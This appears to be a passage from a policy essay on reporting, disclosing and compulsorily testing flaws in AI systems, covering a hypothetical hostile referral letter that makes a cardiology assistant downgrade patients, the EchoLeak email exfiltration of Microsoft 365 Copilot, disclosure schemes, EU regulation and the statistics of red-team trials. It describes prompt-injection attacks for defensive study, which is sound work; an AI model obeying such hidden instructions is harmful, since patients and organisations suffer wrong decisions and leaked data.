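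The system partly allows for this. A hospital can mark integrity as especially important, which would raise the letter's score to 9.3, and a restaurant guide can lower its score to 5.7. But the hospital has to make that adjustment itself, and a model supplier that publishes one score for everyone can't know every use. Fazelnia, Moshtari and Mirakhorli (2024), in *Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software*, identify two further gaps. A flaw can make decisions worse without fitting neatly under any of the three ratings, and a fixed score can go out of date as the model changes. They suggest recalculating scores periodically but admit that constant monitoring would be expensive.

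#### Repairing it and telling people

The supplier may not be able to patch the flaw as it would a software bug. It can train the model on the hostile letter and others like it, add a filter, or require approval before the assistant moves a referral down the queue. Only the approval requirement reliably stops the automatic downgrade. Training and filters make the letter less likely to succeed. To be 95% confident that it now succeeds less than 1% of the time, the supplier would need about 300 tries without a success. The supplier should repeat the test after later updates, because a repair to one version of a model may not carry over to the next.

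This also makes it harder to decide what to publish. Once a software patch is out, users can install it before most attackers have studied the flaw. But if the hostile letter still works occasionally after 90 days, publishing its wording would help attackers, and publishing nothing would leave other hospitals unaware of the risk. The testers could describe the letter's effect, name the affected products and list precautions, but share the wording only with suppliers and trusted testers.

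Finally, repairing the assistant doesn't correct the grades it has already given. The clinic needs to know which dates and versions were affected so that staff can reread the affected letters. Even if users don't need to update the software themselves, a notice telling them to take no action could leave patients with wrong grades.

### EchoLeak

One prompt injection flaw has gone through the usual software process of reporting and repair with few difficulties. In January 2025 the security firm Aim Security told Microsoft that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, send confidential company data to an attacker without the victim clicking on anything. Aim called the flaw EchoLeak. According to the paper *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), the first repairs came in April and the full fix in May. Microsoft made the fix on its own servers, so customers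 had nothing to install. The flaw became public on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711, and Microsoft reported no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of a prompt injection "weaponized" to take data from a live AI product. As far as anyone knows, only researchers used it this way, so it is good evidence that such a theft was possible but not that thieves were using the method.

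EchoLeak might not have received a CVE number if Aim had found it two years earlier, because cloud companies used to keep quiet about flaws they could repair without their customers' help. Microsoft's *Toward greater transparency* (2024) announced that the company would start numbering critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers did not need to act. New CVE rules encouraged this for any flaw that could cause significant harm. Microsoft still does this, for example in *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*, another notice that requires no customer action.

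EchoLeak's public record still doesn't fit the format well. The copy published by GCVE (2025), a website that collects vulnerability records, has only a dash where the affected version should be. It also gives two severity scores. Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 because it judged that the attack crossed from one component into another and slightly affected integrity. The US National Vulnerability Database counted only the loss of confidentiality and scored it 7.5. A hospital that handles anything above 9 as an emergency would have done so here only if it used Microsoft's score.

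The same page shows an automated forecast, dated November 2026, of about a 7% chance of exploitation. Such forecasts normally cover the next 30 days, yet Microsoft had fixed the flaw 18 months earlier. A security team that prioritized its work by that figure could waste time on a flaw that no longer affects it.

EchoLeak suited the process mainly because one company owned the whole product, the harm was a clear breach of confidentiality, and the data escaped partly through ordinary software outside the model. Microsoft could close that route without making Copilot immune to injection. The hostile letter fits the process less well because the wrong grade causes harm inside the hospital, without any data having to leave.

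### A wrong dose

Suppose instead that a nurse asks a medical chatbot for a child's dose of a painkiller, and it gives the adult dose even though nobody has attacked it. The nurse notices and wants to report the error.

The chatbot company's security team could reasonably reply that the wrong dose isn't a vulnerability, because the CVE definition requires a weakness that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. On a strict reading, harm to all three is rated zero, so the CVSS score is 0, although the answer could have killed the child. If the company asks the chatbot again and gets the right dose, it may also conclude that there is nothing to repair.

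The company may learn very little from a single wrong answer. Cattell and colleagues compare such errors to a spam filter's occasional mistakes, which everybody expects. Errors are more useful to report when they form a pattern, or when the system should never make them even once. A tenfold overdose for a child surely belongs in the second group. The company might have ordinary software check every dose against a reference table, which would be a better repair than correcting one answer.

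Medicine's own channels for reporting harm suit this case better. In the United States, makers of medical devices must report deaths and serious injuries linked to their products, and clinicians can report problems voluntarily. But the reporting requirement doesn't apply to a chatbot that the law doesn't treat as a device. Its maker might handle the error as a customer complaint, much as Doctronic twice closed a security firm's warning as a support ticket.

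### What AI companies accept

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the reporting policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. Of these companies, 36% had no public channel for reporting a flaw, not even a security email address. Another 40% paid rewards for valid reports, and most of the rest accepted reports without paying. Only 18% mentioned AI flaws.

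The companies that build models did much better than average, as 48% mentioned AI flaws and only 8% had no reporting channel. This is less reassuring for hospitals and law firms, because they usually buy from a developer that uses another company's model. Piao and colleagues recommend that these developers either forward reports to the model's supplier or tell testers which supplier to contact.

Policies that mentioned AI differed sharply in what they would accept.

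| Type of flaw | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Copying the model | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Invented facts | 1 | 6 |

Most of the companies that mention prompt injection would probably accept a report about the hostile letter, but a report about the wrong dose would often be rejected. These numbers are small. A company whose policy doesn't mention AI may still act on a report, as the maker of the coding tool Cursor did when it fixed a prompt injection flaw. The study ends in August 2025, when companies were changing their policies quickly.

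#### Whether some risks are inherent in the product

Companies that exclude certain flaws from their reward programmes have a serious argument. Google states in its policy that "abuse risks are often inherent to product features". A model that can write a convincing letter can also write a convincing fraudulent one, and no patch will separate the two abilities. OpenAI argued that problems with a model's behaviour are a poor fit for reward programmes because they are not "standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". Five companies excluded flaws that testers couldn't reproduce reliably. Google and OpenAI both still accepted reports of such problems through separate channels.

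The argument is sound for the general weakness, because nobody can yet guarantee that a model will ignore every hidden instruction. Paying for every new wording that works would also be a poor use of money, because testers could produce them indefinitely.

But developers can limit the consequences of the general weakness without removing the weakness itself. EchoLeak depended on the same inherent weakness, and Microsoft still closed the route by which the data left. The cardiology assistant has to read letters, but its developer can require a person's approval before it downgrades a referral. Some policies already distinguish the weakness from its consequences. One accepts manipulated output only if it changes a victim's account or data, which would cover an altered referral.

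The claim that flaws "cannot be fixed directly" has also held up poorly. OpenAI has since made its models much harder to fool by training them on a large supply of working attacks. A report can therefore be useful as training material even if it doesn't lead to its own patch. Anthropic has paid testers to find jailbreaks that work across many subjects.

Hospitals need to know about risks that no one can repair. If a chatbot sometimes gives adult doses for children and its maker can't stop it, that is a reason to warn paediatric wards. Piao and colleagues recommend tracking reports about harmful content, though they don't ask companies to pay for them. They recommend this because discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the publicly recorded incidents they studied, while only 5% of companies accepted reports about such problems.

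### Proposals for a different kind of report

Several groups have proposed a process that would accept both the hostile letter and the wrong dose.

Cattell and colleagues call their process coordinated flaw disclosure. They define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside a model's stated intent and scope, so a tester doesn't have to show that anyone could attack the model. The company first publishes what the system is for and what it can't do. The tester then submits sample inputs, the resulting outputs, and an explanation of how those outputs contradict the company's statement. If the company rejects the report, the tester can appeal to an independent panel, which may look at the company's confidential data before deciding.

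The panel is the best part of the proposal, because without it a company would be the sole judge of reports about its own product. The main risk is that companies will promise very little. A chatbot maker could declare dosing questions out of scope while knowing that nurses ask them every day. Cattell and colleagues would counter this by automatically adding any use to the scope once it becomes common enough, but someone independent would have to measure how people use the product.

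FLARE-AI addresses the problem of where to send a report. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts. The existing forms had between seven and 53 fields, and only three systems allowed anonymous reports. Their own form has six required fields and up to 30 in total. Reporters first indicate whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The form redirects cases involving this material, which is illegal even to possess. Reporters can then download the report or send it to several organisations at once, in a machine-readable format.

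Fazelnia and colleagues propose a central database in which each flaw would have 15 entries, including the affected model, the root cause, the severity and how to reduce the risk.

| Proposal | What a report contains | Who receives it | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated flaw disclosure (Cattell and colleagues) | Sample inputs and outputs, and how they contradict the company's stated intent and scope | The company, then an independent panel on appeal | A trial planned for the DEF CON hacker conference in 2024 |
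| AI vulnerability database (Fazelnia and colleagues) | 15 entries, from the affected model to the remedy | A central public database | A proposal |
| FLARE-AI (Longpre and colleagues) | 6 to 30 fields, depending on the flaw | Any of dozens of developers, security agencies and incident databases that the reporter chooses | A public demonstration, with promises from several recipients |

None of them has much of a record yet. FLARE-AI looks the most likely to last, since organisations such as the CERT Coordination Center, which has long handled software flaws, have agreed to receive its reports. But Longpre and colleagues don't report how many people have used it or whether it led to any flaw being repaired sooner. Databases also need steady contributions. The volunteer-run AI Vulnerability Database displayed only 40 vulnerabilities, all from 2022 and 2023, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence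 for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026).

The two larger proposals would work well together. FLARE-AI can't make a company accept the reports it delivers, but a panel can settle disputes. The panel doesn't find the other companies affected, so FLARE-AI would still be needed for that. Neither proposal ensures that hospitals and clinics learn of flaws. FLARE-AI sends reports mainly to developers, agencies and databases, so a clinic would learn of a flaw in its assistant only if one of them passed the news on. The clinic's contract could require the developer to do so.

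### Compulsory reporting under the Cyber Resilience Act

All these arrangements are voluntary. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of software and connected devices sold in Europe to report a vulnerability in their product once they learn that someone is actively exploiting it, and any severe incident that affects the product's security. An early warning is due within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72. For a vulnerability, a final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Manufacturers must send the reports to a national incident-response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and tell affected users. From December 2027, they must also have a policy on coordinated vulnerability disclosure.

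The Act would probably apply to the power station's assistant if the station had bought it as a software product. If the assistant's maker learned that an attacker had used a false log entry to cancel a safety test, it would have a day to report it. The Act's definition of a vulnerability is broad enough to include a weakness in a model, though manufacturers may dispute particular cases. It is less clear whether the Act would apply to a law firm's research tool, because it doesn't generally cover a stand-alone service that people use through a website.

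A flaw counts as "exploited" only if a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission, so one that an authorised red team finds doesn't trigger the reporting duty. EchoLeak probably wouldn't have triggered it either, as nobody had evidence of a real attack. This limit keeps the authorities from receiving too many test results and gives manufacturers time to make repairs quietly, but other users may not learn of a flaw until an attacker has used it successfully somewhere.

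The Act excludes medical devices, because the EU already regulates their security separately. The cardiology assistant would probably count as a device in Europe, where the law has no direct equivalent of the US exemption for software that supports a clinician's decision. Its maker would then have to report serious incidents under the device rules, normally within 15 days and sooner if a patient has died. Those rules apply when an incident has harmed or could have harmed someone's health, whether or not an attacker caused it.

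They therefore suit the case of the wrong dose better than the Cyber Resilience Act would, if the chatbot is a device. They are less suited to a hostile letter that makes the assistant reveal another patient's record, since a leak may not injure anyone. Data-protection law would normally require the hospital to report that leak, but the report would concern the patients' data, and the assistant's other customers might never see it. The exclusion sensibly avoids two sets of rules for one product, but it means that an attack on the cardiology assistant wouldn't trigger the Act's 24-hour warning to the incident-response team and ENISA, whereas an attack on the power station's assistant probably would.

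### Legal privilege and the duty to share

A company must be willing to release a test report before anyone can share it. Lawyers sometimes advise clients to commission security tests through a law firm so that legal privilege may protect the results. In the United States, attorney–client privilege covers confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, and a related rule protects material prepared for an expected lawsuit. If either applies, the family of an injured patient usually can't make the company hand over the report.

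Privilege can encourage testing and frank reporting, because testers may write less frankly if they expect a hostile lawyer to read their report, and a developer that fears the results may not run the test. But privilege depends on confidentiality. A hospital that gives a privileged report to a regulator will often lose the right to withhold it from others, because most US federal appeals courts have refused to let companies share such material with the government and still withhold it from people who sue them. Sending the report to another hospital is usually even riskier. Lawyers' advice to keep the report confidential then conflicts with the safety of other patients, since a letter that fools one clinic's assistant may fool the same product everywhere.

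Companies that give up this sharing may get less protection than they expect. After the bank Capital One had a large data breach in 2019, its lawyers commissioned a report from a security firm. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank to hand over the report, because the bank would have commissioned a similar one anyway for business reasons. The bank had also given the report to about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant. In 2021 the law firm Clark Hill lost a similar dispute over a report on an attack against its systems.

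On that reasoning, a routine adversarial test before a hospital buys an assistant is unlikely to qualify for privilege, since its main purpose is to decide whether the product is safe to use. Privilege also doesn't cover the underlying facts. A court can require an engineer to say whether the assistant followed hidden instructions during a test, even if the report stays secret.

The hospital can avoid most of the conflict by keeping two documents. One would be an ordinary technical record that the hospital expects to share, listing the letters tried, the versions tested, the number of successes and the repairs. The other would contain its lawyers' advice about liability. The separation has to be real. Clark Hill said it had run two separate investigations, but the court found little evidence of the second.

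Under a 2005 federal law, US hospitals can also send safety analyses to a patient safety organisation, which collects confidential reports from many hospitals and can circulate the lessons without naming anyone. The law generally keeps these analyses out of court, although it doesn't protect original medical records or reports that a regulator requires. It covers healthcare providers but not software developers, so a developer's own test results would get no protection. Utilities have a comparable programme for security information that they voluntarily give the federal government, and sharing information through it doesn't waive privilege. Law firms have no obvious equivalent, and their duty of confidentiality to clients makes sharing harder.

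For most organisations, the purchase contract is again the simplest place to settle this. The cardiology clinic could require the developer to tell it within a few days about any attack that works on the assistant, including one found at another hospital. The notice would need to include only the attack's effect, the affected versions and dates, and what to do in the meantime. The developer can provide those facts without disclosing its lawyers' advice, and the clinic can start rereading letters the same day.

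## Compulsory testing, and how much testing is enough

Companies run most of the tests described so far by choice or at a customer's request. However, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), known as the Digital Operational Resilience Act or DORA, requires large financial firms to let skilled testers attack their live systems while an authority supervises. This practice, called threat-led penetration testing, is the strictest precedent for making adversarial testing of AI compulsory.

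### How regulators test banks

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the detailed EU rules, which follow TIBER-EU, a testing framework published by the European Central Bank (ECB). The UK has run a similar scheme, CBEST, since 2014.

The ECB decides which of the most significant banks to test, and national authorities decide for all other firms. The starting list includes banks whose failure could damage the financial system, payment companies that handled more than €150 billion in each of the previous two years, clearing houses, and the largest exchanges and insurers. An authority can excuse a firm if its size and technology don't justify a test, and can add other kinds of firm. In the UK, a firm can also volunteer, or the regulator can request a test after an incident, according to the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*.

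The chosen firm hires an outside company to find out who might attack it and how. That company proposes scenarios based on real attackers, and the firm picks at least three, one of which may involve a threat nobody has seen yet. This exception would matter for AI at a power station, because a test based only on recorded attacks might leave out prompt injection.

A team of at least three people then attacks for at least 12 weeks. Its manager needs five years' experience and the others need two. A firm can use its own staff if the authority agrees, but must bring in outsiders for every third test. Only a small control team at the firm knows about the attack. If the attackers get stuck, the control team can give them access to the next system so they have time to test it. Hospital testers who can't fool the referral assistant could likewise show a cardiologist an altered summary and see what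 happens.

DORA requires a test at least every three years, although the authority can change the interval, according to Springlex's *Advanced testing of ICT tools, systems and processes based on TLPT* (2022). The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) explains that, because of the cost, firms aren't expected to test more often. A CBEST test takes 9 to 12 months on average.

The authority approves the scope, the threat report and the attack plan before the attack begins. Afterwards it sees reports from the attackers and the defenders. The Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide* also tells testers to report a firm that presses them for a favourable result or leaves vulnerable systems out of the scope.

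Neither scheme has a pass mark. The firm must submit a plan within eight weeks of the EU authority accepting the test reports. The plan must give the cause of each weakness, the remedy, the expected completion date and the staff responsible. The EU regulation sets no common deadline for the repairs.

The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) covers 13 tests, in which the attackers used 469 successful tactics, or about 36 per test. Many of the weaknesses were basic, such as unpatched systems, passwords kept in spreadsheets, and help desks that didn't check who was calling. These results are good evidence that skilled attackers still get into important firms, but weaker evidence that compulsory testing makes firms safer. The report doesn't compare tested firms with untested ones, and basic weaknesses remain common after 11 years of the scheme. The Bank warns that quick repairs often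 leave the underlying problem in place.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act covers more sectors than DORA but requires less testing. Its strictest duties for applications apply to "high-risk" systems. Under Article 15, these systems must be accurate, robust and secure enough for their purpose throughout their life. Providers must protect them against outsiders who try to change their output, including with inputs designed to make the model err. A referral letter containing a prompt injection fits that description, although the article doesn't mention prompt injection.

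Article 9 requires the provider to test the system before sale, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance. It doesn't set the thresholds or require anyone to imitate an attacker. For a medical device, an independent organisation called a notified body normally checks the provider's evidence. For court and infrastructure systems, the provider usually does its own assessment.

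These duties were due to start in August 2026 for most uses, but amendments adopted that year postponed them.

| Use | High-risk? | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiology assistant that grades referrals | Probably, as a medical device that a notified body must assess | 2 August 2028 |
| Software that sorts emergency patients by urgency | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Assistant that helps a judge research the law or apply it to the facts | Yes, unless it does only a narrow or preparatory task | 2 December 2027 |
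| Law firm's research or drafting assistant | Generally not | No date |
| AI that serves as a safety component in road traffic, digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Power station assistant that drafts work orders | Uncertain, since it depends on whether a failure would endanger people or property | 2 December 2027, if it counts |

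The date for medical devices may not be final, because in December 2025 the Commission proposed removing them from the Act's direct requirements and regulating their AI through the device rules.

The exception for preparatory tasks could matter a great deal for AI used in courts, because a provider might argue that an assistant only summarises filings and leaves the judge to decide. But a hidden instruction in a filing, like the one in the Brazilian labour claim, would take effect in the summary. The provider first decides whether the exception applies, and it has to record its reasons so that a regulator can challenge them later.

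The Act separately requires makers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk" to carry out and document adversarial testing. A model is presumed to pose this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a threshold that the leading models exceed. The requirement has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it with fines since August 2026. Companies may do the testing themselves, but a voluntary code of practice calls for independent evaluators in most cases.

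This testing mainly targets very large harms, such as help with biological weapons or a loss of human control. A model could do well on it and still follow an instruction hidden in a letter. The maker of the cardiology assistant therefore can't rely on the model supplier's test, and the Act doesn't require an independent red team to test the assistant in the clinic either.

### Proposals in the United States and the UK

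The US has no general requirement for independent adversarial testing of AI. The closest federal proposal is probably the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It would require developers of the most advanced systems to put them through a Department of Energy testing programme before release, and would fine those who didn't at least $1 million a day. Unless Congress passes the bill before its session ends in January 2027, supporters will have to introduce it again.

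California's law on the most advanced models, in force since January 2026, requires developers to disclose how they use outside evaluators but doesn't require them to hire any. US agencies published advice on independent testing in October 2026, but following it is voluntary. Both measures focus on the model itself. The proposed annual penetration test for US hospitals would cover systems in clinical use, but it could miss an attack that arrives as a letter written to manipulate an AI system.

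In the UK, the most concrete plans are again in finance. The Bank of England will include threats from advanced AI in its 2027 test of whether financial firms can keep services running during a cyber incident, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). The test prepares firms for attackers who use AI, but it doesn't check whether a bank's own AI assistant would obey a customer's hidden instruction.

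The UK government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, would let regulators designate suppliers to services such as hospitals and utilities as critical. It doesn't require adversarial testing of AI, but regulators could require such tests much more easily if they had the power to regulate suppliers directly.

### What a clean result is worth

The AI Act requires thresholds but doesn't specify any, and Schwartz and colleagues observe that benchmarks rarely define "adequate" performance for a particular policy either. Calculation can show how much risk a test has ruled out, but not how much risk a hospital should accept.

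Suppose testers send the cardiology assistant *n* hostile letters and none of them works. If each letter has the same chance *p* of working, independently of the others, the probability of this clean result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean result would have been only 5% likely:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 in the rule of three comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives the upper limit at 95% confidence, so 300 trials with no successful attack support an attack success rate below about 1%. The true rate could be far lower, but 300 trials are too few to show that.

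A 1% attack success rate can still be unsafe because attackers can try more than once. Over 100 attempts, the probability of at least one success is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

| Clean trials | Highest success rate still plausible | Chance that at least one of 100 attempts works at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | Over 99% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |

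A hospital can also work out how much testing it needs from the risk it is willing to accept. If it expects 100 hostile letters over the life of the assistant and wants at most a 5% chance that any of them works, the success rate per letter can be no higher than about 0.05%. Showing that would take roughly 5,800 trials with no successful attacks. If cardiologists reliably caught half of the altered summaries, about 2,900 would be enough. If a person had to read the original letter before any referral moved down the queue, the hospital could accept a weaker result from the model, provided staff actually read the letters.

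If one of 300 letters works, the upper bound rises to about 1.6%. Testers may then repair the assistant and test again, but they should use new letters and count only the trials after the repair. Otherwise they may be measuring only whether the developer blocked the letter they found.

Running thousands of trials on a computer is fairly cheap, but it costs much more to write letters that differ in ways that matter and to have someone with clinical knowledge check the summaries.

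#### When the trials are not independent

The formula assumes that every trial is a fresh draw from the attacks the assistant will face. Testers can break this assumption without noticing, for example by running ten letters 30 times each to reach 300 trials. If each letter either works every time or never works, the testers have learned about only ten letters, and the upper bound is about 26%.

Attackers deliberately break the assumption that every attempt has the same chance of success. Someone who learns from each failure makes the hundredth attempt better than the first, so the 63% in the example could be too low. In the Google DeepMind test described earlier, attacking agents succeeded in 13% of scenarios with 150 queries and in 34% with up to 320. If every query had had the same chance of success, the second figure would have been about 26%. With only 100 scenarios, the difference could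 be partly luck, but we would expect it if the attackers were learning.

The 63% could also be too high, because sending the same useless letter 100 times achieves nothing. The clinic has some protection because the sender never sees the summary. But a patient does see the appointment date, and somebody with their own access to the product could practise on it first.

A clean result is therefore strongest as evidence about the attacks and attackers in the test. Testers should report how many different letters they wrote, how many times they ran each one, and whether they could change a letter after seeing it fail. Without these details, a hospital that reads "300 trials, no failures" can't tell whether the upper bound on the failure rate is 1% or 26%.

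### What should trigger a new test

Model updates cause a further problem, because 300 trials without a failure on one version don't bound the failure rate of the next. The new version may be safer, but it needs its own tests to show that.

The financial sector's testing timetable is too slow for AI models. An EU firm has up to six months to define the scope. Gathering intelligence then typically takes about four weeks, the attack at least 12 weeks, the final reports up to ten weeks, and the repair plan up to another eight. The whole process takes about 14 months if the firm uses all the time allowed. Anthropic published test results for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Opus 5 in July and Opus 5.5 in September, so a regulator could easily receive a repair plan for a model that the firm had already replaced twice.

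Three years between tests is starting to look long even for ordinary software. *When machines attack* (Yong, 2026), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, describes how the most advanced AI models reduce the expertise, time and resources needed for a sophisticated attack. UK regulators have also warned that AI is shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and an attack on it (Financial News, *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch*, 2026).

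For AI systems, events are a better guide than the calendar.

| Event | Why the old result may not hold | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| The provider changes the model or system prompt | The assistant may respond differently to the same letter | The stored hostile letters, then new ones |
| The assistant gains a tool, a permission or a new source of documents | An attack can do more damage or arrive by a new route | The new actions and the new route |
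| Researchers publish a new kind of attack, or better attacking models appear | The old test may have been too easy | The new attacks, even if the assistant hasn't changed |
| An attack works at another hospital or on a similar product | The assistant may share the weakness | That attack and variations on it |
| Staff change how they use the assistant | They may have stopped catching its mistakes | Altered summaries of invented patients |
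| A year passes with none of these | Small changes may have gone unnoticed | The whole system |

The stored letters are mainly useful for catching an update that makes the assistant worse. If an old letter works again, the hospital should postpone the update or withdraw one of the assistant's permissions. The failure of every letter is much weaker evidence of safety, because developers may have trained the model on those attacks.

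Attacks on other companies' products belong on the list because different suppliers' products often share weaknesses. Sinha and colleagues describe researchers who found a way to extract training data from OpenAI's models. OpenAI patched the flaw after the researchers reported it, but Google later released models with the same flaw.

The AI Act covers only part of this list. A provider must repeat its assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that it didn't plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or the system's purpose. Replacing the underlying model would often qualify, but a provider could avoid a new assessment by including the replacement in the original one, much as a US device maker can with a change control plan. More importantly, the discovery of a better attack doesn't count as a modification, so although the provider must keep the system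 secure throughout its life, the Act doesn't specifically require it to repeat the test when a new attack appears.

### Whether the financial model would work elsewhere

Three features of the bank tests would help other sectors. An authority approves the scope, so the supplier can't limit the test to a model it already knows will pass. The attack covers staff as well as software. Somebody outside the firm checks that the firm has a plan to address each weakness.

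The plans would have to change, though, because a bank can often close a finding by patching a server, and no such patch exists for prompt injection. Sinha and colleagues compare such AI flaws to Spectre, a family of processor weaknesses that also has no general fix. In its plan for a hostile letter, a hospital would instead list the permissions it had removed, the checks it had added and how much risk remained.

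#### Cost and scarce testers

The biggest obstacle to testing every hospital this way is the number of people it would take. A test that occupies three full-time testers for 12 weeks takes 36 person-weeks. The US has roughly 6,000 hospitals, so testing each of them every three years would mean about 2,000 tests a year, which would require about 1,500 full-time testers. That figure excludes the people who gather intelligence and the regulator's staff. The UK, which has one of the world's most experienced schemes, reported on 13 tests in 2025.

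EU law lets financial firms use less experienced testers in exceptional circumstances, which suggests that officials expected a shortage of experienced ones. Testers who understand both language models and cardiology must be even rarer.

The Bank of England introduced a cheaper, complementary scheme called STAR-FS in 2024, which extends threat-led testing to more firms. A test of one AI assistant could also be much smaller than a simulated attack on a whole bank. But a cheap test that anyone can pass might be worse than no test, because hospitals would trust the certificate.

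#### Dependence on a few suppliers

Testing at every hospital would also be wasteful. If 300 hospitals use the same referral assistant, most of their testers would attack the same software and underlying model. The model supplier may also refuse to let a single hospital test, since it loses little by turning down a small customer.

The EU rules allow a better approach, the pooled test, in which several financial firms that depend on the same supplier are tested together, with one firm in charge. At least one scenario must attack the supplier's own systems. Hospitals could test the referral assistant in the same way. The supplier would deal with one team instead of 300, and would find it much harder to refuse.

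European supervisors can also directly oversee technology suppliers that are critical to the financial sector. Their first list, published in November 2025, has 19 suppliers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Health and energy regulators would probably need a similar power over model suppliers, because a hospital often has a contract only with the application's developer, not with the company that supplies the model.

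When customers pool their testing, a flaw missed by the one team doing it is missed for all of them. Using a different team for each test would reduce this risk, and so would letting outside researchers attack a copy of the product between tests.

#### Which organisations should have to test

Financial authorities choose firms for compulsory testing by how much damage their failure would do. In healthcare, the product is often a better unit than the hospital. An assistant that reads letters from strangers at 300 hospitals and can delay care should have an independent test, even if each hospital is small. A program that formats discharge letters for one clinic probably doesn't need one. The provider could pay for the test, as banks do, and the regulator could approve the tester and the scope.

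Most hospital testing would have to use copies of live systems and invented patients, because a hospital can't undo a missed heart attack the way a bank can usually reverse a mistaken payment. The British scheme already allows exceptions to live testing for legal and ethical reasons.

Utilities are the closest match because the largest are few, already answer to security regulators and could cut off whole regions if they failed. The ECB's framework expressly allows countries to include telecommunications and utility companies. A regulator could require a full test of a large power company's AI, with attacks on physical equipment confined to a test bench. A three-month red team would be a poor use of money for small water companies, which have more basic weaknesses to fix.

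Compulsory testing suits law firms least. No authority supervises both the firms and the products they use, and a two-lawyer firm can't be expected to pay for a test that costs more than it earns in a year. However, a national court system that uses one AI assistant for thousands of judges could commission an independent test and publish a summary, and law firms using the same product would benefit.

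#### Whether compulsory tests would slow down repairs

Suppliers could reasonably object that compulsory tests might make patients less safe. Anthropic's 2026 results for Claude suggest that a new version can be much harder to attack than the one it replaces. If every update had to wait for a 12-week test, hospitals would spend those weeks using the more vulnerable version.

This is a strong argument against requiring the full test before every update, but not against testing. A provider could run a few thousand automated trials on a new version in a day or two and release it if the results were no worse than before. The independent team would run a full test once a year, and sooner if the assistant gained a new power, such as moving referrals down the queue by itself. The provider would have to keep that power switched off until the test was finished, but security updates would go ahead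 in the meantime.

Each hospital would still have to test its own staff with altered summaries, because a pooled test can't show whether its cardiologists open the letters. The hospital could report the share of altered summaries its staff caught to the pool's testers, who could use it to decide how many clean trials the assistant needs.
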